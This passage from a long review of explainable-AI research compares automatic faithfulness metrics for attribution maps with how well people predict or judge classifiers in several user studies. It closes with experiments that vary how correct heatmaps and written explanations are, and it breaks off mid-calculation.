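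*More Than Words* (2021), a study of text classifiers, distinguishes two kinds of test in which people use the parts of the input that the explanation marks, either to reproduce the model's output or to give the true label. For the husky in the snow, a map that leaves only the snow visible would help people reproduce the model's output but make it impossible to give the true label. Other studies measure how accurate people and AI are as a team.

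### Guessing a text classifier's output

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Dong Nguyen (2018) asked online workers to guess the output of a small neural network. The network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and newsgroup posts as coming from a forum on Christianity or one on atheism. Each text was shown with the 10 or 20 words highlighted that an attribution method had ranked as the strongest evidence for the network's output. Five workers judged each highlighted text, for a total of 8,100 judgements on reviews and 7,200 on posts. Nguyen included many texts that the network had misclassified, such as 62 of the 162 reviews, so that workers could not do well by giving the true label.

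The highlights came from LIME with 500 or 5,000 altered copies of the text, from the gradient, from word omission (Occlusion applied to words) or from a random choice of words. Nguyen scored the methods in two ways, both by deleting words from most to least important. The switching point is the share of words that must be deleted before the network's predicted class changes, so lower is better. AOPC here is the fall in the probability of the predicted class over the first ten deletions, so higher is better.

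| Highlighted words | Switching point, reviews (%) | AOPC, reviews | Correct guesses, reviews (%) | Switching point, posts (%) | AOPC, posts | Correct guesses, posts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4 | 0.008 | 52.2 | 88.8 | 0.011 | 61.6 |
| LIME, 500 copies | 19.7 | 0.213 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 0.128 | 74.0 |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 6.6 | 0.243 | 85.1 | 25.9 | 0.139 | 76.1 |
| Word omission | 6.4 | 0.244 | 86.8 | 26.6 | 0.142 | 74.4 |
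| Gradient | 6.4 | 0.244 | 85.1 | 22.3 | 0.142 | 79.0 |

The switching point ranks the five sets of highlights in the same order as the workers' accuracy does on the posts, and in nearly the same order on the reviews. The differences between the three best methods are small, though, and Nguyen notes that they are not consistent across the two datasets.

Nguyen's "moderate" correlations come from a different calculation, made across individual highlighted texts and separately for each combination of true label and output. For AOPC, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.37 on the reviews. On the posts, the highest was 0.34, two were not significant, and one was −0.16, the opposite sign from what Nguyen expected.

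Random highlights alone could produce correlations of this size. One fifth of the texts had random highlights, and workers did far worse on those texts. The published averages imply that a variable recording only whether the highlights were random correlates with accuracy on the reviews at 0.26 to 0.36 or more, depending on the kind of output. AOPC did about as well as this variable on the network's errors and worse on its correct outputs. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that AOPC can distinguish between reasonable methods.

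Two other comparisons in the study are more convincing. In the first, LIME used 5,000 altered copies instead of 500, which makes it more accurate without changing the display. Workers' accuracy rose by 5.3 points on the reviews and by 2.1 points on the posts, though the rise on the posts could be chance. In the second, Nguyen replaced some of the gradient's top ten words for each review with random words. The last column of the table averages the results over all the reviews.

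| Words replaced | AOPC | Correct guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 | 85.5 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.204 | 79.9 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.149 | 75.6 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.085 | 73.8 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.041 | 64.6 |

Accuracy fell at every step, and replacing just two words lowered it by almost 6 points. The number of highlighted words stayed the same, so the drop must be due to which words were highlighted.

The network's confidence may also make the correlations across texts understate the link between automatic scores and human accuracy. When the network is very confident in its output, more words have to be deleted before the output changes, so every method scores worse on that text. But workers guessed confident outputs more accurately. After Nguyen controlled for confidence and the kind of output, a 0.1 higher AOPC was associated with about 5 points higher accuracy on the reviews.

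Some highlights scored well on the deletion metric but misled workers. In one post from the atheism forum, the highlighted words included "thank", "mail" and "discussions". These words are more common in the Christianity forum, and the network's output changed after only a few deletions. But they don't suggest either forum to a reader, and workers wrongly guessed that the network had answered "atheism". Nguyen suggests showing how often each word occurs in the two forums, or also highlighting the evidence against the output.

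### Estimating how often an image classifier is right

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested whether maps help people judge a ResNet50. They recruited 168 graduates in information or communication technology and included 166 of them in the main results. Each participant saw maps from one of three methods (Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation). For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with maps and estimated what percentage of the class the network classified correctly. They then predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

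The table gives the results and the three metrics Kares and colleagues used to measure faithfulness, which they call fidelity. Monotonicity here is the correlation between a map's values and the class probability as pixels are inserted, and higher values are better.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the estimates (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong answers on the six photographs (%) | 37 | 39 | 40 |
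| Deletion score | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |

People with Grad-CAM maps gave significantly better estimates than either other group. On the six photographs, they significantly outperformed only the LIME group. No group scored far above chance on that task, and nobody did it without maps, so the results can't show that any of the maps helped.

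Kares and colleagues conclude that Guided Backpropagation did best on the metrics, since it came first on four of seven, including deletion and monotonicity. But the insertion score ranked Grad-CAM first, as the human results did. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as Englebert and colleagues do, puts Guided Backpropagation only slightly ahead of Grad-CAM, at 0.782 to 0.774. Also, three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so a metric that ranked them at random would match the human order one time in six.

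The display may also have helped Grad-CAM. Its heatmaps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photographs were faint and Guided Backpropagation's maps had no photograph behind them. Kares and colleagues placed the original photograph above every map to reduce this difference, but people still had to match the map to the photograph by eye.

Kares and colleagues then tested, separately for each method, whether people's estimates were better for classes whose maps had better scores. The next table shows how many points the error of the estimate would rise if the score rose by 1. An asterisk marks a result they report as significant.

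| Score | Sign if better scores help | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Positive | 2.4 | 43.4* | 24.3* |
| Insertion | Negative | −6.9 | 0.5 | 9.5* |
| Monotonicity | Negative | −5.5 | 32.4* | −0.9 |
| Localization | Negative | −13.8* | −17.8* | −5.4 |

Lower (better) deletion scores were associated with more accurate human estimates for all three methods, significantly so for two. For Guided Backpropagation, a deletion score 0.05 lower was associated with an estimate about 2 points closer to the truth. However, better insertion scores for LIME and better monotonicity scores for Guided Backpropagation were associated with less accurate estimates. Kares and colleagues call such associations counterintuitive and conclude that the metrics cannot replace user studies.

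The study is weak evidence both for the deletion score and against the other two, and the asterisks probably overstate it. Each analysis had hundreds of estimates but only 12 classes, and so only 12 values of each score. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. Someone who estimated 75 per cent for every class would be wrong by 5 points where the true figure was 80, and by 35 points where it was 40. If the class at 80 per cent also happened to have a better deletion score, the analysis would show an association even if this person had never looked at a map.

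### Recognising an emotion from the marked pixels

*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) compares rankings of three methods. Its full title describes metrics with and without humans as "Not Correlated", but the paper gives no correlation coefficient. The participants did not predict a model's outputs.

Biessmann and Refiano showed 62 online workers photographs of happy and angry faces. Each face appeared first with only the 5 per cent of pixels ranked highest in its attribution map visible, then with more, up to 60 per cent. At each step, the worker answered "happy", "angry" or "I don't know". The maps came from the plain gradient, LRP and Guided Backpropagation. The workers recognised the emotion best with Guided Backpropagation and worst with the gradient, and the gap was widest when about 15 per cent of the pixels were visible.

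The researchers computed the automatic score by running the classifier on the same partly hidden faces and measuring how well it recognised the emotion, which resembles an insertion test. No method was consistently best, and the gradient scored highest at some steps even though people did worst with it.

The difference may arise because Guided Backpropagation mostly marks edges, as Kares and colleagues observe, so its top pixels could look like a line drawing of a face. A person can recognise a smile in such a drawing whether or not the classifier relies on those edges. The experiment therefore tested whether people could do the task from the marked pixels, while the automatic score tested whether the network could. The experiment did not test whether faithful maps help people understand the network.

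The automatic score was also a poor test of faithfulness in this case. According to the longer version of the study, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), the classifier was right on about 59 per cent of the 114 happy and angry faces in the dataset. Always answering "happy" would have been right on 61 per cent. When the classifier mistakes an angry face for a happy one, a faithful map should mark the pixels that led to the mistake. Showing the classifier only those pixels would tend to preserve the error, and the error would count against the map.

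### Deciding whether a label is correct

Giang Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured human-AI team accuracy. They showed 320 lay participants photographs, each with the label and confidence score from a ResNet-34, and asked whether the label was correct. About half saw ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the others saw only dogs of 120 breeds.

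In each experiment, one group got no further help. A second group saw attribution maps from Grad-CAM, and a third saw maps from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small region that best preserves the class score. A fourth saw maps from a program that outlines the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class whose internal features in the network were most similar to the photograph's.

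| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet (% correct) | Dogs (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Object outline that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heatmap were not significant, but people scored higher with similar images than with either Grad-CAM or the object outlines. On the dogs, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or similar images than with no explanation. These averages come from a difficult mix of photographs in which two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored 67 per cent. Half of the wrong labels were there because the researchers had altered the image slightly to fool the network.

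Giang Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match how often easy and hard cases occur in the full datasets. On ImageNet, people who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and people with heatmaps were right up to 88.8 per cent of the time. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8 per cent of the time. On the dog photographs, the rule was right 81.1 per cent of the time, and people did worse than this both with heatmaps and with the confidence score alone. Most participants knew everyday objects well but could not tell similar breeds apart.

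The researchers then compared people's accuracy on each image with how well the image's map matched a box that someone had drawn around the object. They used three localization metrics:

- the overlap between the map and the box
- whether that overlap exceeded one half
- whether the map's highest point fell inside the box

For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22, 0.15 and 0.21. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. The analysis covered 150 correctly classified photographs per dataset.

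These correlations would probably look weak even if localization mattered a good deal. An average of only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of map, so the photograph's measured accuracy depended mostly on chance. If the true accuracy of the photographs averaged 80 per cent and had a standard deviation of 15 points, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.2.

### Why localization results do not carry over to faithfulness

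Giang Nguyen and colleagues mention deletion as a common metric but did not test it, so their correlations cannot show whether more faithful maps help people. Localization metrics penalise a faithful map when the classifier relies on the background, as with the husky in the snow. They can also penalise one when the classifier relies on only part of the object. If a classifier recognises a bird only by its beak, a faithful map overlaps little with a box around the bird, and a less faithful map that marks the whole bird scores better.

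The object outlines are more informative about faithfulness, because they contain no information about the classifier. People did about as well with them as with Grad-CAM, which suggests that faithfulness made little difference to these decisions. This evidence is not conclusive, because people with object outlines tended to reject more labels, which helps when most labels are wrong. Also, neither attribution method clearly improved on the confidence score, so there was little benefit that faithfulness could explain.

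Giang Nguyen and colleagues also narrowed the comparison by dropping the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study, because the maps looked too noisy to be useful. Such scattered maps often do well on deletion, so they left out the cases most likely to combine a good deletion score with a hard-to-read map.

According to Kares and colleagues' summary of HIVE, a 2022 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people predicted above chance with Grad-CAM maps, and localization metrics did not indicate how well people could judge whether an output was correct. Like the study by Giang Nguyen and colleagues, HIVE provides evidence against using localization metrics in place of user studies, but no direct evidence about the deletion metric.

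### Reviewing cases with a risk model

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied decisions based on tables of data, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. Only 5 of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and only one of the five datasets concerned fraud, although the paper describes a realistic fraud-detection setting with professional analysts and 3,735 case reviews. The other datasets concerned maternal health, income and two kinds of credit risk.

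Participants saw a model's risk score. In most cases they also saw an explanation, made up of a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions and short sentences based on them. They answered "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. Each participant also reviewed some cases without an explanation.

All eight variants of the explanations used Shapley values, the average contributions that SHAP approximates, but they differed in what replaced an absent feature. Keeping the method and the display fixed removes much of the variation in appearance that complicates comparisons of image maps.

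The researchers measured faithfulness with a deletion score based on the model's uncertainty instead of its class score. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the case after removal of the top $k$ of its $d$ features, and let $H$ be the entropy of the output, which is highest when the model gives both answers a probability of one half. The score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{H(x^{(k)}) - H(x^{(0)})}{H(x^{(d)}) - H(x^{(0)})}$$

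A lower value means that uncertainty rose sooner, which counts as better. The insertion score adds features back and measures how quickly confidence returns.

The table gives the odds of a correct decision and of a higher confidence rating relative to no explanation, and the odds of a "clear" rating relative to the average explanation. A value of 1 means no difference.

| What replaces an absent feature | Deletion | Insertion | Correct decision | Confidence | Clarity |
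|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The feature's average | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in a range, all equally likely | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values taken together from real cases | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Real values, drawn separately for each feature | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
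| Values that would change the output | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with chosen outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

The variant with the best deletion score was the least clear, and the one with the best insertion score was the second least clear. The clearest variant tied for the worst insertion score. None of the variants significantly affected whether decisions were correct, but several made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead people to rely too much on a model.

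They also tested whether a case's scores predicted how people rated its explanation, after allowing for the case's difficulty. Neither deletion nor insertion was positively associated with clarity or confidence. They did not run this test on the correctness of decisions. The averages in the table give correlations with the odds of a correct decision of −0.04 for deletion and −0.21 for insertion. With eight variants, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant, so both values are weak evidence either way.

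The experiment also cannot rule out a practical benefit. The variant with the highest odds ratio for a correct decision, 1.19, had a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80 per cent of the time without explanations, that interval would correspond to anything from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 7.

Entropy is flawed as a measure of faithfulness because it can miss a reversal in the model's prediction. A fraud probability of 95 per cent has the same entropy as one of 5 per cent. If removing one feature moves the output from the first value to the second, the entropy does not change, even though that feature decided the outcome. The deletion score also depends on the order of all the features, up to 54 of them, while people saw only four. Two explanations could therefore have different deletion scores and look the same on the screen.

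### Comparing single inputs and comparing methods

The table shows which scores each study compared with which human measure, and across what.

| Study | Human measure | Automatic score | Compared across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong Nguyen | Guesses of the output | Word deletion | Single texts, with all methods pooled |
| Kares and colleagues | Estimates of the network's accuracy | Deletion, insertion, monotonicity and others | Three methods, and 12 classes within each method |
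| Biessmann and Refiano | Recognition of an emotion | The network's performance on the marked pixels | Three methods |
| Giang Nguyen and colleagues | Judgements of the network's labels | Localization | Single images within each method |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | Ratings of clarity and confidence | Deletion and insertion, based on entropy | Single cases, with all variants pooled |

A researcher choosing an attribution method needs to know whether methods with better average scores help people more. Comparing images within one method shows instead whether people do better on the images where that method scores well. The two results can differ. In the study by Kares and colleagues, better deletion scores went with better estimates within each method, but the method with the best average deletion score did not have the best estimates.

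Comparing across single inputs gives many data points, but the inputs differ in difficulty and in the model's confidence, which affect both the score and the person's performance. When methods are compared, everyone can see the same inputs, but there are usually only a few methods, and their maps look different. Colin and colleagues compared methods, so a weak correlation across images doesn't confirm their result, nor would a strong one contradict it.

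In the studies of images and tables by Kares and colleagues and by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, different explanations scored best on deletion and insertion. When two measures of faithfulness differ on which explanation is best, people's results can't match both, so a mismatch with one is not clear evidence about faithfulness itself.

It remains open whether automatic scores predict performance better for professionals. Giang Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0 per cent, and the six who saw similar training images averaged 76.7. The difference is only about two standard errors, and no group of experts worked without an explanation. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the five professional analysts typically decided about 12 per cent faster than the others but were no more accurate.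 Neither study reports how automatic scores relate to performance for its experts separately.

### Why the study of text found a clearer link

Dong Nguyen's result is the best evidence in this group that a deletion test can track human performance. Several features of the experiment made this link easier to find, and some of them are also good reasons to take the result seriously.

One is the wide range of faithfulness among the methods, which ran from choosing random words to finding nearly the smallest set of words needed to change the output. Colin and colleagues also had a group with uninformative maps, but they compared Utility with deletion scores only for the six real methods. The link between automatic scores and human performance was also unclear among Dong Nguyen's three best methods.

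The appearance of the maps mattered less as well. Every method highlighted 10 or 20 words, so scattered maps could not make one method seem more or less faithful than another. Unlike a heatmap over a photograph, the highlights also showed people what the evidence was, such as the word "terrific".

Deleting words was probably also a better test of faithfulness than deleting pixels. A review missing ten words is still a list of words, and it seems closer to a text classifier's usual input than a photograph with scattered black pixels is to an image classifier's. Nguyen partly checked this with a second, linear classifier, whose true word contributions are known. Both deletion measures ranked the true contributions first on both datasets. But in a linear model, deleting the largest contributions first is by construction close to the best possible order, so the check shows only that the measures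 work on simple models.

The most important difference is that the highlights stayed visible while people guessed. Every method highlighted words that supported the network's output. A method that was better at finding these words got a better deletion score and also made the output easier to guess from the highlights.

In Hase and Bansal's experiment, people predicted a model's output on inputs shown without explanations, and LIME had no clear effect on their accuracy for film reviews. Dong Nguyen's workers could see the highlights, and their accuracy was 33 percentage points higher with LIME's best version than with random words highlighted. Random highlights may be worse than none, which would explain part of that gap. The rest could come from what people read off the highlights, which would not help them with a new review that has none.

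## Experiments that vary how correct an explanation is

Maps from one attribution method may help people more than maps from another because they are more faithful, but the maps usually also differ in how scattered, coarse or bright they look. Researchers can isolate the effect of correctness by taking one kind of map, making it wrong by chosen amounts without changing its appearance, and randomly assigning people to the different versions. If people with more correct maps then predict the model's behavior better than the others do, by more than chance can explain, correctness must be the cause.

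Baer and colleagues varied how correct heatmaps were in an experiment with 200 people. Those who saw fully correct heatmaps predicted 69 per cent of the outputs, while those whose heatmaps were 70 per cent correct did barely better than guessing.

### A peak or a valley in a noisy curve

Participants looked at curves, each a time series of 200 points, and predicted whether an AI would label the curve Class A or Class B. Every Class A curve contained a peak, and every Class B curve contained a valley. The peak or valley was 30 points long and could be anywhere in the curve.

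The researchers added the peak to a random walk, a line that moves up or down in small random steps. The peak was 1 unit high and the step size was 0.15, so over 30 points the walk typically drifts by about $0.15\sqrt{30} \approx 0.8$. Each curve was therefore full of accidental bumps nearly as large as the peak. People needed the heatmap to know where to look, and they had no prior knowledge to rely on.

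There was no real AI. A program generated each curve together with its label, and the researchers presented the label as the AI's output. They therefore knew exactly which 30 points determined each output, which let them produce heatmaps of known correctness:

1. Mark the 30 points of the peak or valley.
2. Shift the marked region to the left or right until it overlaps the true region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent.
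3. Add noise at a random 30 per cent of the time points, which lowers values inside the marked region and raises them outside it.
4. Smooth the result.

The noise and smoothing made the heatmaps resemble those of real attribution methods. Both were the same at all four levels, so only the position of the highlight changed. At 55 per cent overlap, the highlight was 13 or 14 points away from its correct position. Almost half of the highlighted stretch was then random walk, and the tip of the peak, assuming it was in the middle, was just inside the edge of the highlight.

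Each participant saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's output 20 times with feedback, then 20 times without feedback as a test. The heatmap stayed visible in both phases, whereas Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the test. The heatmap could not reveal the answer, because it showed where the peak or valley was but not which of the two it was.

Keeping the heatmap visible during the test affects what the test measures. People needed the heatmap in training to discover the rule, and again for every test curve to find where the rule applied. Someone who had learned the rule perfectly could still fail if the highlight was in the wrong place. Since each person had the same level of correctness in both phases, the test scores alone cannot separate the effect of correctness on learning the rule from its effect on applying it.

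### How the tests separate "no difference" from "not enough data"

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons before collecting data. They compared each lower level with 100 per cent and each level with the next one down. A non-significant result could mean that there was no real difference or that the study had too few people to detect one, so they ran two tests on each pair of groups. They used the first to check whether the group with less correct heatmaps had lower accuracy, and the second to check whether the data ruled out a drop of 10 percentage points (two of the 20 test curves) or more.

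| | Drop of 10 points or more ruled out | Drop of 10 points or more not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Drop detected | Small but detectable | Meaningful reduction |
| No drop detected | No meaningful difference | Inconclusive |

The label "meaningful reduction" overstates the test results. It means that accuracy fell, possibly by as much as 10 points, but the tests don't show that it fell by at least that much.

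### The effect of correctness

The table shows how each group did. Guessing would give an average of 50 per cent.

| Overlap with the true region (%) | People | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 69.0 | 23.7 |
| 85 | 51 | 62.5 | 17.9 |
| 70 | 50 | 54.4 | 13.1 |
| 55 | 48 | 52.5 | 12.5 |

The next table gives the five planned comparisons.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% confidence interval | Result |
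|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to 1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to 3.2 | No meaningful difference |

This is strong evidence that correctness affects prediction. The p-values for the two large drops from 100 per cent are about 0.0001 and 0.00002, and the drop from 85 to 70 per cent has a p-value of 0.006. The researchers did not correct for making five comparisons, but all three drops would still be statistically significant if they had divided the usual 5 per cent threshold by five.

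The comparison between explanations that are 85 and 100 per cent correct is the most relevant one for anyone choosing between two reasonably good methods, but its result is inconclusive. The data are consistent with a loss of almost 15 points and with no loss. One reason is that people's scores varied more than Baer and colleagues had planned for. They expected an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points, but with the actual variation, the difference had to be about 10 points for them to have that chance. If the true loss is 6.6 points, a study would need about 125 people per group to have the same chance of detecting it.

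### Two clusters of participants

Few of the people who saw fully correct heatmaps scored near the average of 69 per cent. Their scores formed two clusters, one high and one near 50 per cent. Of the 51 people, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. Someone guessing would do this about once in 170 attempts, so nearly all of those 23 must have learned something. If the other 28 averaged 50 per cent, the 23 averaged about 92 per cent.

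At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 curves right. Guessing on 20 curves produces a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points, and these two groups had standard deviations of 13.1 and 12.5, so most of the variation between people was probably luck. Wrong heatmaps greatly reduced the number of people who succeeded at all, rather than taking a few points off everyone's score.

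Even with fully correct heatmaps, more than half of the people scored below 80 per cent on a task with a simple rule, and the reason can't be determined from the study. The curves may account for some of the errors, since the random walk sometimes hides the peak or valley so well that even the right rule gives the wrong answer. But this would affect everyone in the group, and many people still did very well.

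### What people thought the rule was

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders checked whether each answer mentioned local peaks or valleys.

| Overlap (%) | Right rule | Wrong rule | No pattern, or only the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85 | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70 | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55 | 2 | 33 | 13 |

With fully correct heatmaps, 12 of the 14 people who named the right rule also scored at least 80 per cent on prediction. But they were only about half of the 23 people who scored that high. Of the other 11, nine named a wrong rule, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some may have had trouble describing a peak in an abstract curve. Others may have learned which highlighted shapes go with which class without forming a correct idea of what the AI was doing. These cases can't be told apart from a single written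 answer, so accurate prediction is good but incomplete evidence of understanding.

The answers also help separate the heatmap's two roles, in learning the rule and in applying it. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, only 6 of 98 people named the right rule, so the wrong highlights probably stopped most people from learning it. At 85 per cent, 17 people named it, but only 8 of them scored at least 80 per cent. The other 9 may have learned the rule but had trouble applying it, because the highlight was slightly off on every test curve. The numbers are small, though, and chance could almost explain the difference between 8 of 17 and 12 of 14.

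Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured overlay, for example by saying that the AI "focused on the hot areas". Their main difficulty may have been understanding what a heatmap is for.

### The weak link with self-reported understanding

Participants also rated statements about the explanations. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40 per cent in the group with 70 per cent overlap and 37 per cent in the group with 55 per cent overlap, although both of these groups were mostly guessing.

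The five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83), but no higher than 0.24 with accuracy. Their correlations with accuracy were somewhat stronger for fully correct heatmaps (0.28 to 0.43) and mostly close to zero in the other groups.

This result was almost inevitable in the two groups with the least correct heatmaps, because most differences in accuracy there were luck. Luck does not explain the result in the group at 85 per cent, where some people clearly did better than others but most ratings still bore little relation to accuracy. Users of a real attribution method usually can't check how correct its maps are, so their feeling of understanding gives them little reason for confidence.

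### A threshold or a floor

Baer and colleagues take the results as a sign of a threshold between 70 and 100 per cent overlap, above which people can learn from a heatmap despite its errors. Below the threshold, few people can use the heatmap, so more errors make no difference.

A steady decline would fit the averages about as well. Accuracy fell by about half a point for each point of overlap lost between 100 and 70 per cent. At that rate, the group at 55 per cent would have scored 47, but people can get about half of the curves right by guessing. Accuracy may therefore have stopped falling only because it was already close to chance.

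The results from 55 to 70 per cent support the claim, at least for this task, that improving a bad map can fail to help anyone until the map becomes good enough. A separate claim is that people tolerate small errors, so improving an already good map brings no benefit. This would matter more to researchers who compete over small differences in deletion scores, but the only test of it here was inconclusive, and the estimated 6.6-point loss is, if anything, evidence against it.

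The two clusters suggest that people either worked out the rule or didn't, so it is plausible that each person needs explanations to reach some threshold of correctness. If that threshold differs between people, a group's average would still decline gradually as explanations become less correct.

In Dong Nguyen's study of film reviews, by contrast, accuracy fell when random words replaced only two of the ten highlighted ones, so people showed no sign of tolerating small errors. The task was different, because readers could use each highlighted word separately, whereas a shifted highlight over a curve can hide the only evidence. Whether there is a threshold, and where it lies, probably depends on the task.

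### What the experiment cannot show

The overlap in this experiment resembles a localization metric and is not a deletion score. The usual objection to localization metrics does not apply here, because the marked region determined the output by construction. Baer and colleagues chose overlap because they could set it to exact levels. They could not do this with a deletion score, which also depends on the replacement value and the class.

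Real attribution methods may also make errors that the experiment didn't test. A shifted highlight is particularly misleading because it draws attention to a neighbouring stretch of curve with its own bumps. A map that missed the same share of the evidence in scattered places might still show people roughly where to look. Other methods might add noise or favour edges.

The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it is unclear whether the worst heatmaps were useless or harmful. The researchers designed the curves so that the relevant region would not be obvious, which suggests that people without heatmaps would also have scored close to 50 per cent. In that case, the fully correct heatmaps raised accuracy by almost 20 points, and the worst ones had little or no effect. Equally wrong heatmaps could lower accuracy in a task that people can do reasonably well without help.

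The simulated AI was always right, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. If a classifier relies on snow to identify wolves, a heatmap that highlights the snow is correct about the classifier but wrong about the task. Baer and colleagues suggest that a future study vary the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately.

### Plainly wrong explanations of good advice

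Other experiments compared correct explanations, mostly in words, with plainly wrong ones and measured the decisions people made with an AI's help. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify birds, first alone and then with the AI's advice and an explanation. The explanations were texts or example pictures, and each participant saw both correct and incorrect ones. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among people who knew little about birds.

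In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with photographs of buildings in three architectural styles. They divided 160 people into four groups of 40. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then six more alone. The AI's advice was always right, but some explanations were incorrect. The language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the incorrect ones described features of the other styles.

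| Help in the main task | Accuracy with help (%) | Accuracy afterwards, alone (%) | Gain over the first test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 51.3 | −2.9 |
| Advice only | 87.9 | 65.4 | 13.8 |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5 | 72.5 | 13.7 |
| Advice and incorrect explanations | 86.0 | 63.3 | 11.2 |

When given advice, people who saw correct explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw incorrect ones (p = 0.021). The advice was always correct, so those who saw incorrect explanations scored lower because they rejected it more often. However, they did not score significantly lower than people who saw only the advice.

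Spitzer and colleagues also claim that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone afterwards, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The difference of about 9 points from the group with correct explanations was not significant (p = 0.085), and most of it existed before anyone saw an explanation. The groups' gains over the first test differed by only 2.5 points.

In *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024), 22 master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot. In six puzzles, the chatbot gave the right answer for an irrelevant reason. In one of these, the task was to find the odd word out. The chatbot correctly chose "flowers", but said the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

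Students answered significantly fewer of these puzzles correctly than puzzles where the right answer came with a good reason (p < 0.001). But the good and bad reasons belonged to different puzzles, so part of the effect could come from differences in how hard the puzzles were. Students' confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of puzzle, which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that the students did not notice the bad reasons. With only 22 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in confidence.

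These experiments consistently show that wrong explanations can worsen decisions, but they provide little evidence about faithfulness, because an explanation counted as correct if it gave true and relevant reasons for the answer. For example, GPT-4o's correct description of a building did not have to reflect how it had classified the building. A person could also reject good advice because the explanation looked suspicious, without having any view of how the AI worked.

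The effect of a correct explanation can reverse when the AI's advice is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written explanations with attribution maps, found that explanations with many errors harmed performance when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, correct explanations misled people into agreeing with it. A study that measures only assisted decisions could therefore find that more correct explanations help or hurt, depending on how often the AI is wrong.

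### Why the effect may not appear when researchers compare methods

Correctness may help people predict a model even though Colin and colleagues found no link between deletion scores and people's predictions. They compared six methods, so they could have missed even a fairly strong link. The time-series experiment suggests three more reasons why a real effect might be hard to see in such a comparison.

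The methods may differ too little in faithfulness. A simple calculation gives some idea of the scale. Suppose a model's class score falls from 1 to 0 in proportion to how much of the 30-point peak has gone. Deletion removes the highlighted points first and then the rest of the curve, in random order within each part. If the highlight covers a share $o$ of the peak, the average deletion score is

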